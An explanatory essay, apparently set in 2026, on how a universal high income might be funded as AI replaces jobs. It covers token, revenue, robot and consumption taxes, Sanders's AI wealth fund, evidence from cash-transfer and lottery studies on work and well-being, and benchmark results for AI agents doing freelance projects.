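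Even a government that followed the rule exactly would have to cut payments when growth slowed. The amount of money it can safely create depends on how fast output is growing, not on how large it is. If growth dropped from 26% a year to 5%, the economy would be richer than ever, but the safe payment to a couple would fall by about four-fifths, from $80,000 to about $15,000.

The government would then have to reduce the checks, accept inflation, or start collecting taxes. Voters who had given up their jobs years earlier would be unlikely to accept smaller checks. Taxes would be a steadier source of money, because revenue depends on the size of the economy and continues when growth stops. The government would therefore need taxes, or income from publicly owned assets, to fund an annual payment that people can safely plan their lives around.

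## May to September 2026: who would pay, and who would own the machines

The US government relies heavily on taxing wages, which Musk expects people to stop depending on. According to the Congressional Budget Office, it collected $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, including about $2.7 trillion from individual income taxes and about $1.75 trillion from payroll taxes, which mostly fund Social Security and Medicare. The corporate income tax brought in only about $450 billion.

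Payroll taxes fall almost entirely on earnings from work. So does most of the income tax, because wages make up about two-thirds of the income that Americans report on their tax returns. If wages bear the same share of the $2.7 trillion income tax, they account for $1.8 trillion of it. Adding payroll taxes brings the total to roughly $3.5 trillion, or two-thirds of federal revenue. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, since tax rates vary with the size and type of income.

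### When a machine takes a taxpayer's job

The couple described earlier pay about $3,000 a year in federal income tax, after the standard deduction and the credit for their child. With the $12,240 in payroll taxes, the government gets about $15,200 a year from their two jobs.

If machines that cost $20,000 a year replace both workers, their employers save $80,000 in wages and $6,120 in payroll tax, so profits rise by about $66,000. At the corporate rate of 21%, the government collects $13,900 on those profits, nearly as much as it lost.

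Tax revenue therefore does not have to collapse when jobs disappear. But rival firms can buy the same machines, and if competition then pushes prices down until the extra profit is gone, the tax on that profit disappears too. The AI company might instead charge more and keep the profit itself, possibly abroad. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that multinational technology companies avoid tax by moving their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

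Higher taxes on the remaining wages would not solve the problem. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula for the most that a wage tax can raise, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, the most the tax can raise is 46% of output. If workers receive 10%, the most it can raise is 9.5%, and the government would have to take 95% of every wage to raise that much. Federal revenue was about 17% of output in fiscal year 2025.

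### Cuban's token tax

Cuban had joked about a "token utilization tax" in his mock prospectus in March. In May he proposed a real one, a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Commercial AI providers would pay it, but open-source models and models that people run on their own devices would be exempt. Digital Today reported that he wanted the tax to raise money, which could reduce the federal debt or help workers who lose their jobs, and to encourage companies to save electricity. He expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, growing 30 to 100 times over a decade, according to Stocktwits' *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation*.

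The table shows what the tax would raise at the full 50 cents.

| Tokens taxed in a year | Revenue | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| 20 quadrillion (enough for Cuban's first $10 billion) | $10 billion | $37 |
| 51 quadrillion (China's current use) | $26 billion | $95 |
| 2 quintillion | $1 trillion | $3,700 |
| 7 quintillion (enough to replace all revenue from wages) | $3.5 trillion | $13,000 |

*'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) puts Chinese use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day. Raising $1 trillion would take about 39 times as many tokens. That is conceivable within a decade, since Hale also reports that China's use has grown a thousandfold. Even then, the couple would receive only $7,400 a year between them.

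The larger difficulty is that the tax is a fixed amount while the price of tokens is falling. At the April 2025 price of $2.50 per million tokens, a 50-cent tax adds 20%. If the price halves every six months, as Kording and Marinescu estimate, it would be about 16 cents two years later, and the tax would be more than three times that. The commentator Dave Friedman estimates that prices fall roughly 200-fold a year, according to The AI Daily Brief. On either estimate, Congress would have to keep rewriting the rate.

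Friedman also objects that tokens are a poor measure of value, because a million of them might produce spam or expert legal analysis. Providers divide text into tokens differently, so a company could cut its tax bill by dividing text into longer pieces, without doing any less work. The same content also takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages.

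Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, called the proposal "just a tax on U.S. companies" that would make foreign models more attractive. He also warned that the government would build a system to track all AI use. Tracking is less of a concern under Cuban's plan, because providers already count tokens to bill their customers, and people who run their own models would not have to report anything. But that exemption would let a firm replace its bookkeeper with an open-source model on its own computers and pay no token tax.

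### A percentage of the price

Irwin and colleagues avoid the problem of falling prices by making the tax a percentage. If the rate is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the tax is 10 cents, and it rises or falls with the bill. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check how many tokens AI providers sold. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so foreign providers would pay too, which partly answers Luckey. But Irwin and colleagues list models that companies host themselves as an unsolved problem.

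*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) favors a tax on AI companies' revenue. It argues that the lasting profit comes from owning a model and its brand, and that revenue reflects this better than a token count does. The simulation doesn't include tokens, so it can't test Friedman's objections directly, but the paper's reasoning seems right.

In August, three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, combined the two approaches in a bill. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise automatically if unemployment went higher. The government would spend the money creating jobs in construction, child care and elder care, not on payments to everyone.

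The automatic increase is a good idea because Congress would not have to agree on a new tax during a crisis. But official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. If millions gave up looking, or if work became optional, the tax might stay at its lowest rate.

A 3% tax on AI companies' revenue would also raise surprisingly little. If those companies one day earned the whole $26.5 trillion a year that SpaceX says the AI market could be worth, the tax would raise about $800 billion a year, or $2,900 per American adult. Much of that revenue would come from other countries, which would want to tax it themselves.

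*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options for Congress, including fees on the water that data centres use, tariffs on AI chips and a tax on windfall profits.

### Should robots pay what workers pay?

Bill Gates argued in August for taxing both tokens and robots, because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". An employer pays payroll tax on a driver but not on a robot. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument and suggests taxing companies' use of AI, partly because nobody knows how to measure the "pay" of an AI worker.

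However, equal tax treatment would not recover the lost revenue. At $2.20 an hour for 5,000 hours a year, the robot in the earlier example costs $11,000 a year and does the work of two and a half drivers. Together, those drivers earned $100,000 and generated $15,300 in payroll taxes. The same 15.3% rate on the robot's cost would raise $1,683, about a ninth as much, and it would raise even less as machines became cheaper.

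Economists who have studied robot taxes mostly recommend small or temporary ones. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) found that a government should tax robots only until the workers who can no longer switch occupations have retired. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) used American data and arrived at a tax of less than 4%. A 4% tax on a $30,000 robot would be $1,200, or about 5 cents for each hour it works, so the driver could compete with it at $2.25 an hour instead of $2.20.

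Both papers studied robots that replace only some workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider in two stages what happens if machines can do everything. In the first, labour loses most of its value but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and they argue that the government should then mainly tax consumption. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription or robot cleaner, but a factory would pay no tax on its robots, because that would discourage companies from building the machines that make everyone richer.

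Americans consume roughly $22 trillion of goods and services a year. A 10% tax on all of it would raise $2.2 trillion, enough to pay every adult about $8,000. The couple would receive $16,000 and come out ahead if they spent less than $160,000 a year. In practice the tax would raise a good deal less, since governments usually exempt things like rent and health care.

The rich pay a consumption tax only when they spend. If Musk, with a fortune of $1.1 trillion, spent $100 million in a year, a 10% tax would cost him $10 million, or about a thousandth of 1% of his wealth. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a constant consumption tax amounts to a tax on wages plus a tax on existing wealth, because people pay it whenever they finally use their money. This is true of money that people mean to spend, but shares also give their owner control of a company, which the owner can use for decades without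 spending anything.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, as Musk expects them to. A tax on human consumption would then miss much of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4% a year.

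*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood about whether companies should pay tax on the AI they use. The answer depends on what the tax is for. Marinescu sees a benefit in slower adoption because it would give workers time to find other jobs, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*. A government that wants to slow adoption for this reason should tax companies' use of AI, but one that wants to fund a high income for everyone needs as much output as possible and should tax consumption instead.

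### Sanders: half of every large AI company

All these taxes would leave the machines with their current owners. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed that the public own half of the companies instead. Under his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in new shares. The Treasury would receive enough shares to own 50% of the company, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the business.

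The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and cast its shareholder votes.

The bill covers data centres, AI chips, large AI models and advanced robotics, so it could apply to both Grok and Optimus. SpaceX would have to separate its AI business from its rocket business. The Treasury would receive shares of every class in proportion, including those with ten votes each. If the new AI company had the same shareholders as SpaceX, Musk's share of the votes in it would fall from about 82% to 41%.

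Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay out 5% a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per person. The couple and their child would get about $3,100. The fund would have to be about 26 times as large to replace their $80,000 income.

Even the first $1,000 is doubtful. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make the payments, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends. The fund would need $350 billion a year in dividends. It would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. SpaceX expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The commission could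 press the companies to pay dividends anyway, but they would then have less to invest.

Sanders's bill could also discourage new investment, because it would apply to shares that a company issues later as well as to existing ones. To raise $10 billion by selling new shares, a company would have to give the Treasury another $10 billion worth, so it would probably borrow the money instead or build less. A surprise tax on existing shares alone would not undo investments that companies have already made, although investors might worry that another would follow.

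The commission's goals might conflict too. It would have to promote workers' welfare and public safety as well as the fund's finances, and its representatives on company boards could put welfare and safety ahead of profit. Sanders said they could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. If they stopped an AI company from selling software that replaces bookkeepers, they would protect one partner's wages in the couple but reduce the dividend meant to support families like theirs.

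Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. But people who relied on the payments would also bear some of the losses, because 5% of a smaller fund would mean smaller payments.

### A check or a share

The bill lists Musk among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, and quotes his April post about "universal HIGH INCOME via checks". The listing overstates his position, because he had proposed payments, not public ownership. On 20 June, two days after Sanders released the text, Musk again called for payments, which he wanted the Treasury to send directly to people.

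A $1,000 check from the Treasury helps a family pay this month's rent as much as $1,000 in dividends does. But Congress can later reduce the checks by passing a smaller budget, while the US Constitution requires it to compensate people if it takes shares they own.

Ownership also gives people a share of future growth. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, a 5% payout to the couple and their child would rise from $3,100 to $31,000 without a new law. A government check would rise only if Congress voted to increase it, and the AI companies' owners could lobby against that.

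Sanders's fund has only some of these advantages, because the Treasury would own the shares and Congress would still control the payments. Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,312 in 2023. For a family of three, that was a drop from about $9,900 to $3,900.

The government could instead give the shares to individuals, which Korinek and Lockwood call "universal basic capital". If it divided $7 trillion equally, each American would own about $20,600 in AI shares. Congress would find these much harder to take back. But people could sell them. If the couple lost both jobs, their family's $61,800 would last about nine months at their present spending, and then they would have no shares left. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also make the shares useless in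 an emergency.

OpenAI's Sam Altman used to advocate a UBI and helped fund a study of cash payments, but in an interview with The Atlantic he favoured "collective ownership". *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) dates the interview to April and says Altman turned his back on UBI. Knight dates it to May and says, more mildly, that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. Altman's alternatives were a public wealth fund and "universal basic compute", which would give each citizen a stake in computing power.

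Universal basic compute would fit Restrepo's model, in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. But each person would have to get a share of total compute, because a right to a fixed number of tokens would lose three quarters of its value in a year if token prices halved every six months.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic still puts taxes first. In an essay in June he wrote that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity", Roll Call reported. He has suggested funding income support with taxes on AI companies and capital gains, and he mentioned "universal capital accounts" as another option. Investors owe capital gains tax only when they sell, so even a much higher rate would collect nothing on Musk's SpaceX shares while he kept them.

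Altman and Amodei both run companies that would have to pay these taxes or hand over these shares, so both their support and the details matter. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Sanders told reporters that the public also needs the power to "say no" to harmful developments, which a stake without votes would not provide.

### Who would agree to pay

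Politicians began discussing such payments well before any country had a plan to fund them. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the UK's investment minister, told the Financial Times that Britain would need "some sort of UBI" and retraining to "soft-land those industries that go away". He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for a basic income. Stockwood was describing help for workers whose industries shrink, and he expected them to retrain, presumably for other jobs. Rogelberg's headline nevertheless presents this as a step towards the future Musk expects, in which jobs become unnecessary.

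Marinescu also sees a case for a UBI as insurance, because unemployment benefits usually require a work record. But she worries that those who gain most from AI, perhaps even Altman and Musk, will refuse to pay for it. Sanders made a related complaint in June, saying that AI companies are harder to negotiate with because they can spend money against their opponents in elections.

Irwin and colleagues give another reason to act early. A government that depends on taxes from workers needs those workers to prosper. If it depended instead on taxes from AI companies, it would have less reason to care about everyone else, much as some oil states can neglect their citizens. They overstate the comparison by saying that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the first two. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but looks after its citizens well,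 and it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Its example supports their advice to settle the rules before the money arrives.

In June President Trump seemed open to public ownership. He said he would soon talk to AI companies about government stakes in them, and that "pieces could be given to the American public". At the Republican convention in Dallas on 9 September, he instead promised $5,000 in cash to every adult citizen if Republicans won the midterm elections in November.

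The payments would cost about $1.3 trillion, according to Axios' *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* (2026). Vice President Vance said tariffs would cover them, but tariffs brought in about $300 billion a year, less than a quarter of the cost. The government would probably have to borrow the rest, on top of a deficit of about $2 trillion. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, warned of "a real risk" that inflation would accelerate, because prices were already rising quickly and the economy had little spare capacity. The couple would get $10,000, about six weeks of their wages.

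Trump's promise of $5,000 shows how much a payment can depend on politics, though he did not present the money as compensation for jobs lost to AI. The promise was conditional on Republicans keeping control of Congress, which would still have to authorise the checks. He also kept changing who would qualify, as Political Wire's *Trump Keeps Changing Who Gets His $5,000 'Dividend'* (2026) noted in October. He had already offered a "tariff dividend" and a "DOGE dividend", named after the cost-cutting office that Musk once led, and neither had arrived. In a September poll by The Economist and YouGov, 21% of registered voters and 45% of Republicans thought he would definitely or probably pay the $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress.

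## July 2026: would people still work, and would they be content?

On 2 July 2026, Musk wrote on X, "Work will be optional." He was replying to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had predicted that AI would make expert knowledge cheap and available to almost everyone. Some people replied to Musk that they could not bear to be without work.

Musk told Rishi Sunak that anyone who wanted a job could still have one, but he did not say who would employ them. People can grow vegetables for pleasure on their own, but a nurse needs patients, and the bookkeeper in the couple described earlier needs a firm that prefers a person to much cheaper software. In a photo caption, IBTimes UK reported that Musk and Palihapitiya agree that cheaper AI will expand work opportunities. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's remark in 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job".

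Musk has had doubts too. He told Sunak that people might struggle to find meaning without a career, as Fortune (2023) reported. According to Fortune (2024), he told Viva Technology in May 2024 that the chance of a "benign" future was about 80%, but that even then the question would be "one of meaning". He asked whether a person's life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better. His tentative answer, which Fortune quoted later, was that "we may give AI meaning". He may have meant that AI would need people to give it a purpose, but that role would hardly occupy eight billion people.

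An activity can be worth doing even if a machine does it better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still enjoy chess. A chess player needs only a willing opponent, but many people value their job because others depend on it. A bookkeeper who knew that software had already done the accounts would find it hard to feel needed.

Anton Korinek told Fortune that he was concerned about relationships. He cited a Harvard study dating from 1938 that found people get satisfaction from meaningful relationships, and said that most of these now come from work. "Most" seems too strong for people with families and old friends. But unlike most hobbies, a workplace brings people together every day without anyone having to arrange it.

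### What people do with money they need not earn

Sam Altman helped fund one of the best studies on this question, a trial of unconditional cash payments. The research organisation OpenResearch enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose households had an average income of about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

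*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.4 hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. The results are unusually reliable because 96% of participants still answered the main survey near the end.

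Recipients logged their days in a phone app. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and some on travel other than commuting. They did not spend noticeably more time on child care, exercise or self-improvement. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly increase. People in their twenties may have studied more, though the evidence is weak. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found little change in how couples divided work at home.

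The employment gap between the two groups narrowed after the payments stopped and was no longer statistically significant. In *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues planned to follow participants until March 2026 to see which effects last. None of the papers listed in OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* in June 2026 covered that period.

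Many smaller trials seem to contradict these results. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reviews more than 40 American pilots in *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income?* (2026) and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It cites a twelve-month pilot in which full-time employment among participants rose by 10 percentage points. Such a rise proves little without a comparison group, because some people who are out of work when a pilot begins would find a job within a year anyway.

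Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, looked only at the 30 pilots that had a randomly chosen comparison group and reported on employment. On average the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots they reduced it by 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight because half of the 30 pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and with groups that small, chance alone can easily shift the result by 10 points in either direction. Researchers lost touch with an average of 37% of the participants in each pilot.

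### Alaska and the lotteries

Alaska's oil fund has paid every resident a dividend since 1982, usually around $2,000 a person, according to *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023). *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. It found no effect on total employment, but a rise in part-time work of 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

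Jones and Marinescu (the economist who doubts Musk's timetable) think Alaska's dividend creates some jobs because Alaskans spend it locally. If a waiter cuts his hours but his neighbours eat out more often, the restaurant hires someone else. In Musk's future, the restaurant might buy another robot instead.

Lotteries show what people do with much larger sums. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, surveyed about 500 people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. The state paid the big prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years, so they resembled a guaranteed income. Winners earned about 11 cents less from work for each dollar they received.

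In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official records on a large sample of Swedish lottery players. Winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower by about 1.1% of the prize each year, so someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,100 a year less. Golosov, Graber and colleagues found a much larger effect in the tax records of American winners in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2023). Winners' households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, and households with higher incomes cut back more.

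The table applies these rates to the couple described earlier, assuming they keep their jobs and also receive $80,000 a year from the government.

| Evidence | Fall in earnings per extra dollar | What the couple would still earn |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts lottery | 11 cents | $71,200 |
| Swedish lotteries | 4 to 17 cents, depending on age | $66,400 to $76,800 |
| $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois | 29 cents | $56,800 |
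| American winners' tax records | 50 cents | $40,000 |

Even at the highest rate, the couple would keep half their earnings. The lottery figures are less certain than they look because they depend on an assumption about how quickly winners spend their prizes. Vivalt and colleagues found that their participants saved almost none of the money.

### Why none of these studies tests Musk's proposal

A universal high income would be large, permanent and paid to everyone. Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to everyone, but it is small. A lottery prize can last a lifetime, but the winner's friends still have to work. The OpenResearch payments lasted three years, and participants knew they would end, so giving up a good job was risky. Participants did more to look for work in the final year.

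Wages would also be different from those in these studies, which all observed people who could work for ordinary pay. If robots pushed the driver's pay down to $4,400 a year, as in the earlier example, hardly anyone with a high income would drive for the money. The studies therefore probably overstate how many people would keep working in the future Musk describes.

If people received the checks before robots could replace their labour, production would fall as they stopped working. If Americans worked 5% fewer hours, roughly the reduction in the OpenResearch trial, output would fall by about 3%, on the usual assumption that labour accounts for 60% of production. If they halved their hours, it would fall by about a third.

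### More money and well-being

The OpenResearch payments reduced stress and food insecurity, as Rogelberg writes, but these benefits soon faded. Recipients were also more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but by the second the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people got used to the money.

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect apparently did not fade over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The gains may have lasted longer than those in the American trial because a large prize provides more lasting security than payments with an end date. That can't be the whole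 explanation, though, because the gains in the American trial faded well before the money ran out.

Both results describe people who became richer and mostly kept their jobs. They say little about how people would feel without work.

### Unemployment and retirement

Losing a job makes people unhappy, and the lost pay explains only part of it. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed working-age German men over several years and found that when they became unemployed, their life satisfaction fell by far more than their lost income could explain. If that is right, even payments that fully replaced lost wages would leave most of the harm.

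But retired people have no job either, and on average they are about as satisfied as they were when they worked. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, looked at Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, yet they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. The most likely reason is that their status changed. An unemployed man who becomes a pensioner like his neighbours is no longer failing to do what people expect of him.

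Whether people choose to stop working also affects how content they are. Bonsang and Klein (2012), in *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being*, found that Germans who retired voluntarily were less happy with their income and happier with their free time, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who retired against their will were less satisfied overall. A high income would remove the first group's complaint about money, so they might well be more satisfied than when they worked. It would help the second group less. A driver replaced by a robot would be closer to the second group, even if Musk described work as optional.

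Free time seems to be less of a problem. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed Germans to describe the previous day in detail. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities somewhat less than the employed did. But while the employed were at work, the unemployed were doing things that most people like better than work, so their days were about as pleasant overall.

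Older evidence suggests that losing a routine harms people. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though it had stopped charging for them. The researchers had expected people with so much free time to read more. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people more than pay, including a timetable, regular contact with others and a shared purpose. But the villagers were also very poor, and it is hard to know how much of their apathy was due to hunger and worry.

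So status explains much of the harm of losing a job, at least in Germany, where benefits replace part of the lost wage. Nobody has cleanly separated its effect from the effects of losing routine and social contact.

### If hardly anyone had a job

The loss of status from being unemployed might largely disappear if work became optional for everyone, because not having a job would no longer be embarrassing. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found some support for this in British survey data. Unemployed people were less distressed when unemployment was high in their region, or when their partner was also out of work.

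A country where almost nobody works is very different from a region with 10% unemployment, though. Attitudes may also change slowly. Vivalt and colleagues report that people who received $1,000 a month from OpenResearch came to value work more and expressed more negative views of people who did not work, even though some recipients worked less themselves. A universal income might change these attitudes, because everyone would have the same reason not to work.

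The best evidence against the argument from status comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh, where few people had jobs and the government barred Rohingya refugees from formal employment. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 of these refugees. They gave some paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Work improved well-being substantially more than cash alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue temporarily without pay.

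If unemployment hurt only because other people had jobs, work should have made little difference to the refugees there. But refugees have few other things to do. They can't travel freely, join a sailing club or enrol at a university, as people with a high income could. The experiment is good evidence that people need something to do, but weaker evidence that it has to be a job.

### Would people find something else?

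In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might need to work only 15 hours a week, and he worried that they would not know what to do with their free time. He thought they would eventually learn, but that people who had spent their lives striving would find it hard.

Output per person in the United States is now more than five times what it was then, yet a full-time job still takes about 40 hours a week. Most people chose to earn more rather than work less. This could mean they like work, but they also had to pay rent and wanted to keep up with their neighbours. We can learn little from their choices about what they would do if an hour's pay bought almost nothing.

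Optimists can point to retired people, the largest group who already live more or less as Musk describes. Many garden, travel, volunteer and look after grandchildren, and most manage well. But they have usually had a career to look back on, and their friends tend to stop working at about the same age. A 20-year-old who had never been needed at work would be in a different position. Parents could also no longer tell their children to study hard to get a good job.

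The OpenResearch diaries give some reason for doubt, since people did not use their extra free time to retrain or exercise. But they had gained only 12 minutes a day, which is too little to learn a difficult skill. They may also have been tired, and leisure is a good use of time. Vivalt and colleagues point out that recipients showed by their choices how much they valued leisure.

People's reactions would probably differ a great deal. A bookkeeper might be delighted to leave the office and run a choir, while a driver might miss the route and the people on it. A high income would let both choose how to spend their time, but it would not bring back the driver's customers.

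A little work may be enough for people like him. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a survey of about 70,000 British adults to study how much paid work people need for their mental health. People who went from having no job to working up to eight hours a week had a markedly lower risk of mental health problems, and longer hours brought no further benefit. Some of them may have taken a job because they already felt better, so the effect of the work itself could be smaller. If the effect is real, five people could share one full-time job and each get most of the mental health benefit. Somebody would have to organise and probably subsidise this, because an employer who could rent a robot for $2.20 an hour would have little reason to train five drivers.

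## September to December 2026: how far the machines have come, and what has happened to jobs

On 29 September 2026 President Trump brought about 30 technology executives to the White House, and he and Musk spoke to reporters together afterwards. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that Musk said "by FAR the most likely outcome" of advanced AI was an age of abundance with a universal high income. Musk added that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, including himself, was getting.

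According to Stanciuc, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed." He gave the example of human computers, people who once filled whole buildings calculating bank interest by hand, and said nobody wants that work back. He also cited Trump as saying that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong.

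The reporter had a point, because many Americans get their health insurance through an employer. Stanciuc notes that Americans spent an average of $14,775 each on health care in 2024. For the couple described earlier and their child, that would be about $44,000, more than half of the $80,000 they would lose if machines took both jobs. Care for a young family usually costs less than average, but robots would still have to make it far cheaper before the family could do without insurance.

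### Can jobs both change and disappear?

Musk's answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier predictions that probably nobody would have a job and that machines would eventually run out of things to do for people. If that happened, people would have no necessary work to move into.

The two views are compatible if they describe different periods. Gulf News (2026) took Musk to mean that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition. On that reading, the bookkeeper might lose one job to software in 2028, find another, and stop needing a job in 2040. But Musk gave no dates at the White House, and human computers are a poor guide to the later period. They could find other work because the machines that replaced them could only calculate, whereas a machine that can do everything would leave no other work to find.

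People would also have less need for a universal high income if they moved to other jobs, yet Musk made both predictions within a few minutes. He was standing next to a president five weeks before the midterm elections, which may have affected what he emphasised.

Deshbandhu's *एलन मस्क का बड़ा दावा* (2026), a Hindi news report from 30 October, repeats Musk's usual prediction, but it is not good evidence that he said anything new in October 2026. It reports that he "recently" said at the All-In Summit that machines would take over both physical labour and much office work, and its headline adds that having a job would become merely an option. The article doesn't date the event. It may well be about an earlier All-In interview, since The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025) has a transcript of one dated 10 September 2025.

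Musk spoke at length about robots on Tesla's earnings call of 21 October, and was more careful there than at the White House.

### What AI agents can do for pay

According to Fortune, Musk said in January that AI could probably already do half or more of the jobs that do not involve "shaping atoms". AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Other kinds of paid work are harder for them.

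*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made of jobs that freelancers had done for clients. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That is roughly $600 a project. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

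When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the results, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1% and passing 38 of 240 gives 15.8%, so the Center probably ran the remaining 22 later.

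The pass rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, doubling roughly every three months. It is unlikely to keep doubling that fast, since the last projects will presumably be the hardest. If it did, agents would pass every project by the spring of 2027. Part of the gain came from a better setup. In July a second agent played a demanding client, which opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project, three times that of the other models, because its tokens cost more.

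That allows a rough comparison with a person's price. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would cost

$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

against about $600 for a freelancer. In practice it may have spent less, and a client could give it only the kinds of project it does well. If the price of AI work halves every six months, as Kording and Marinescu estimate, the $950 would also fall to about $240 within a year, even if the agents got no better. Stronger models have already come out since July.

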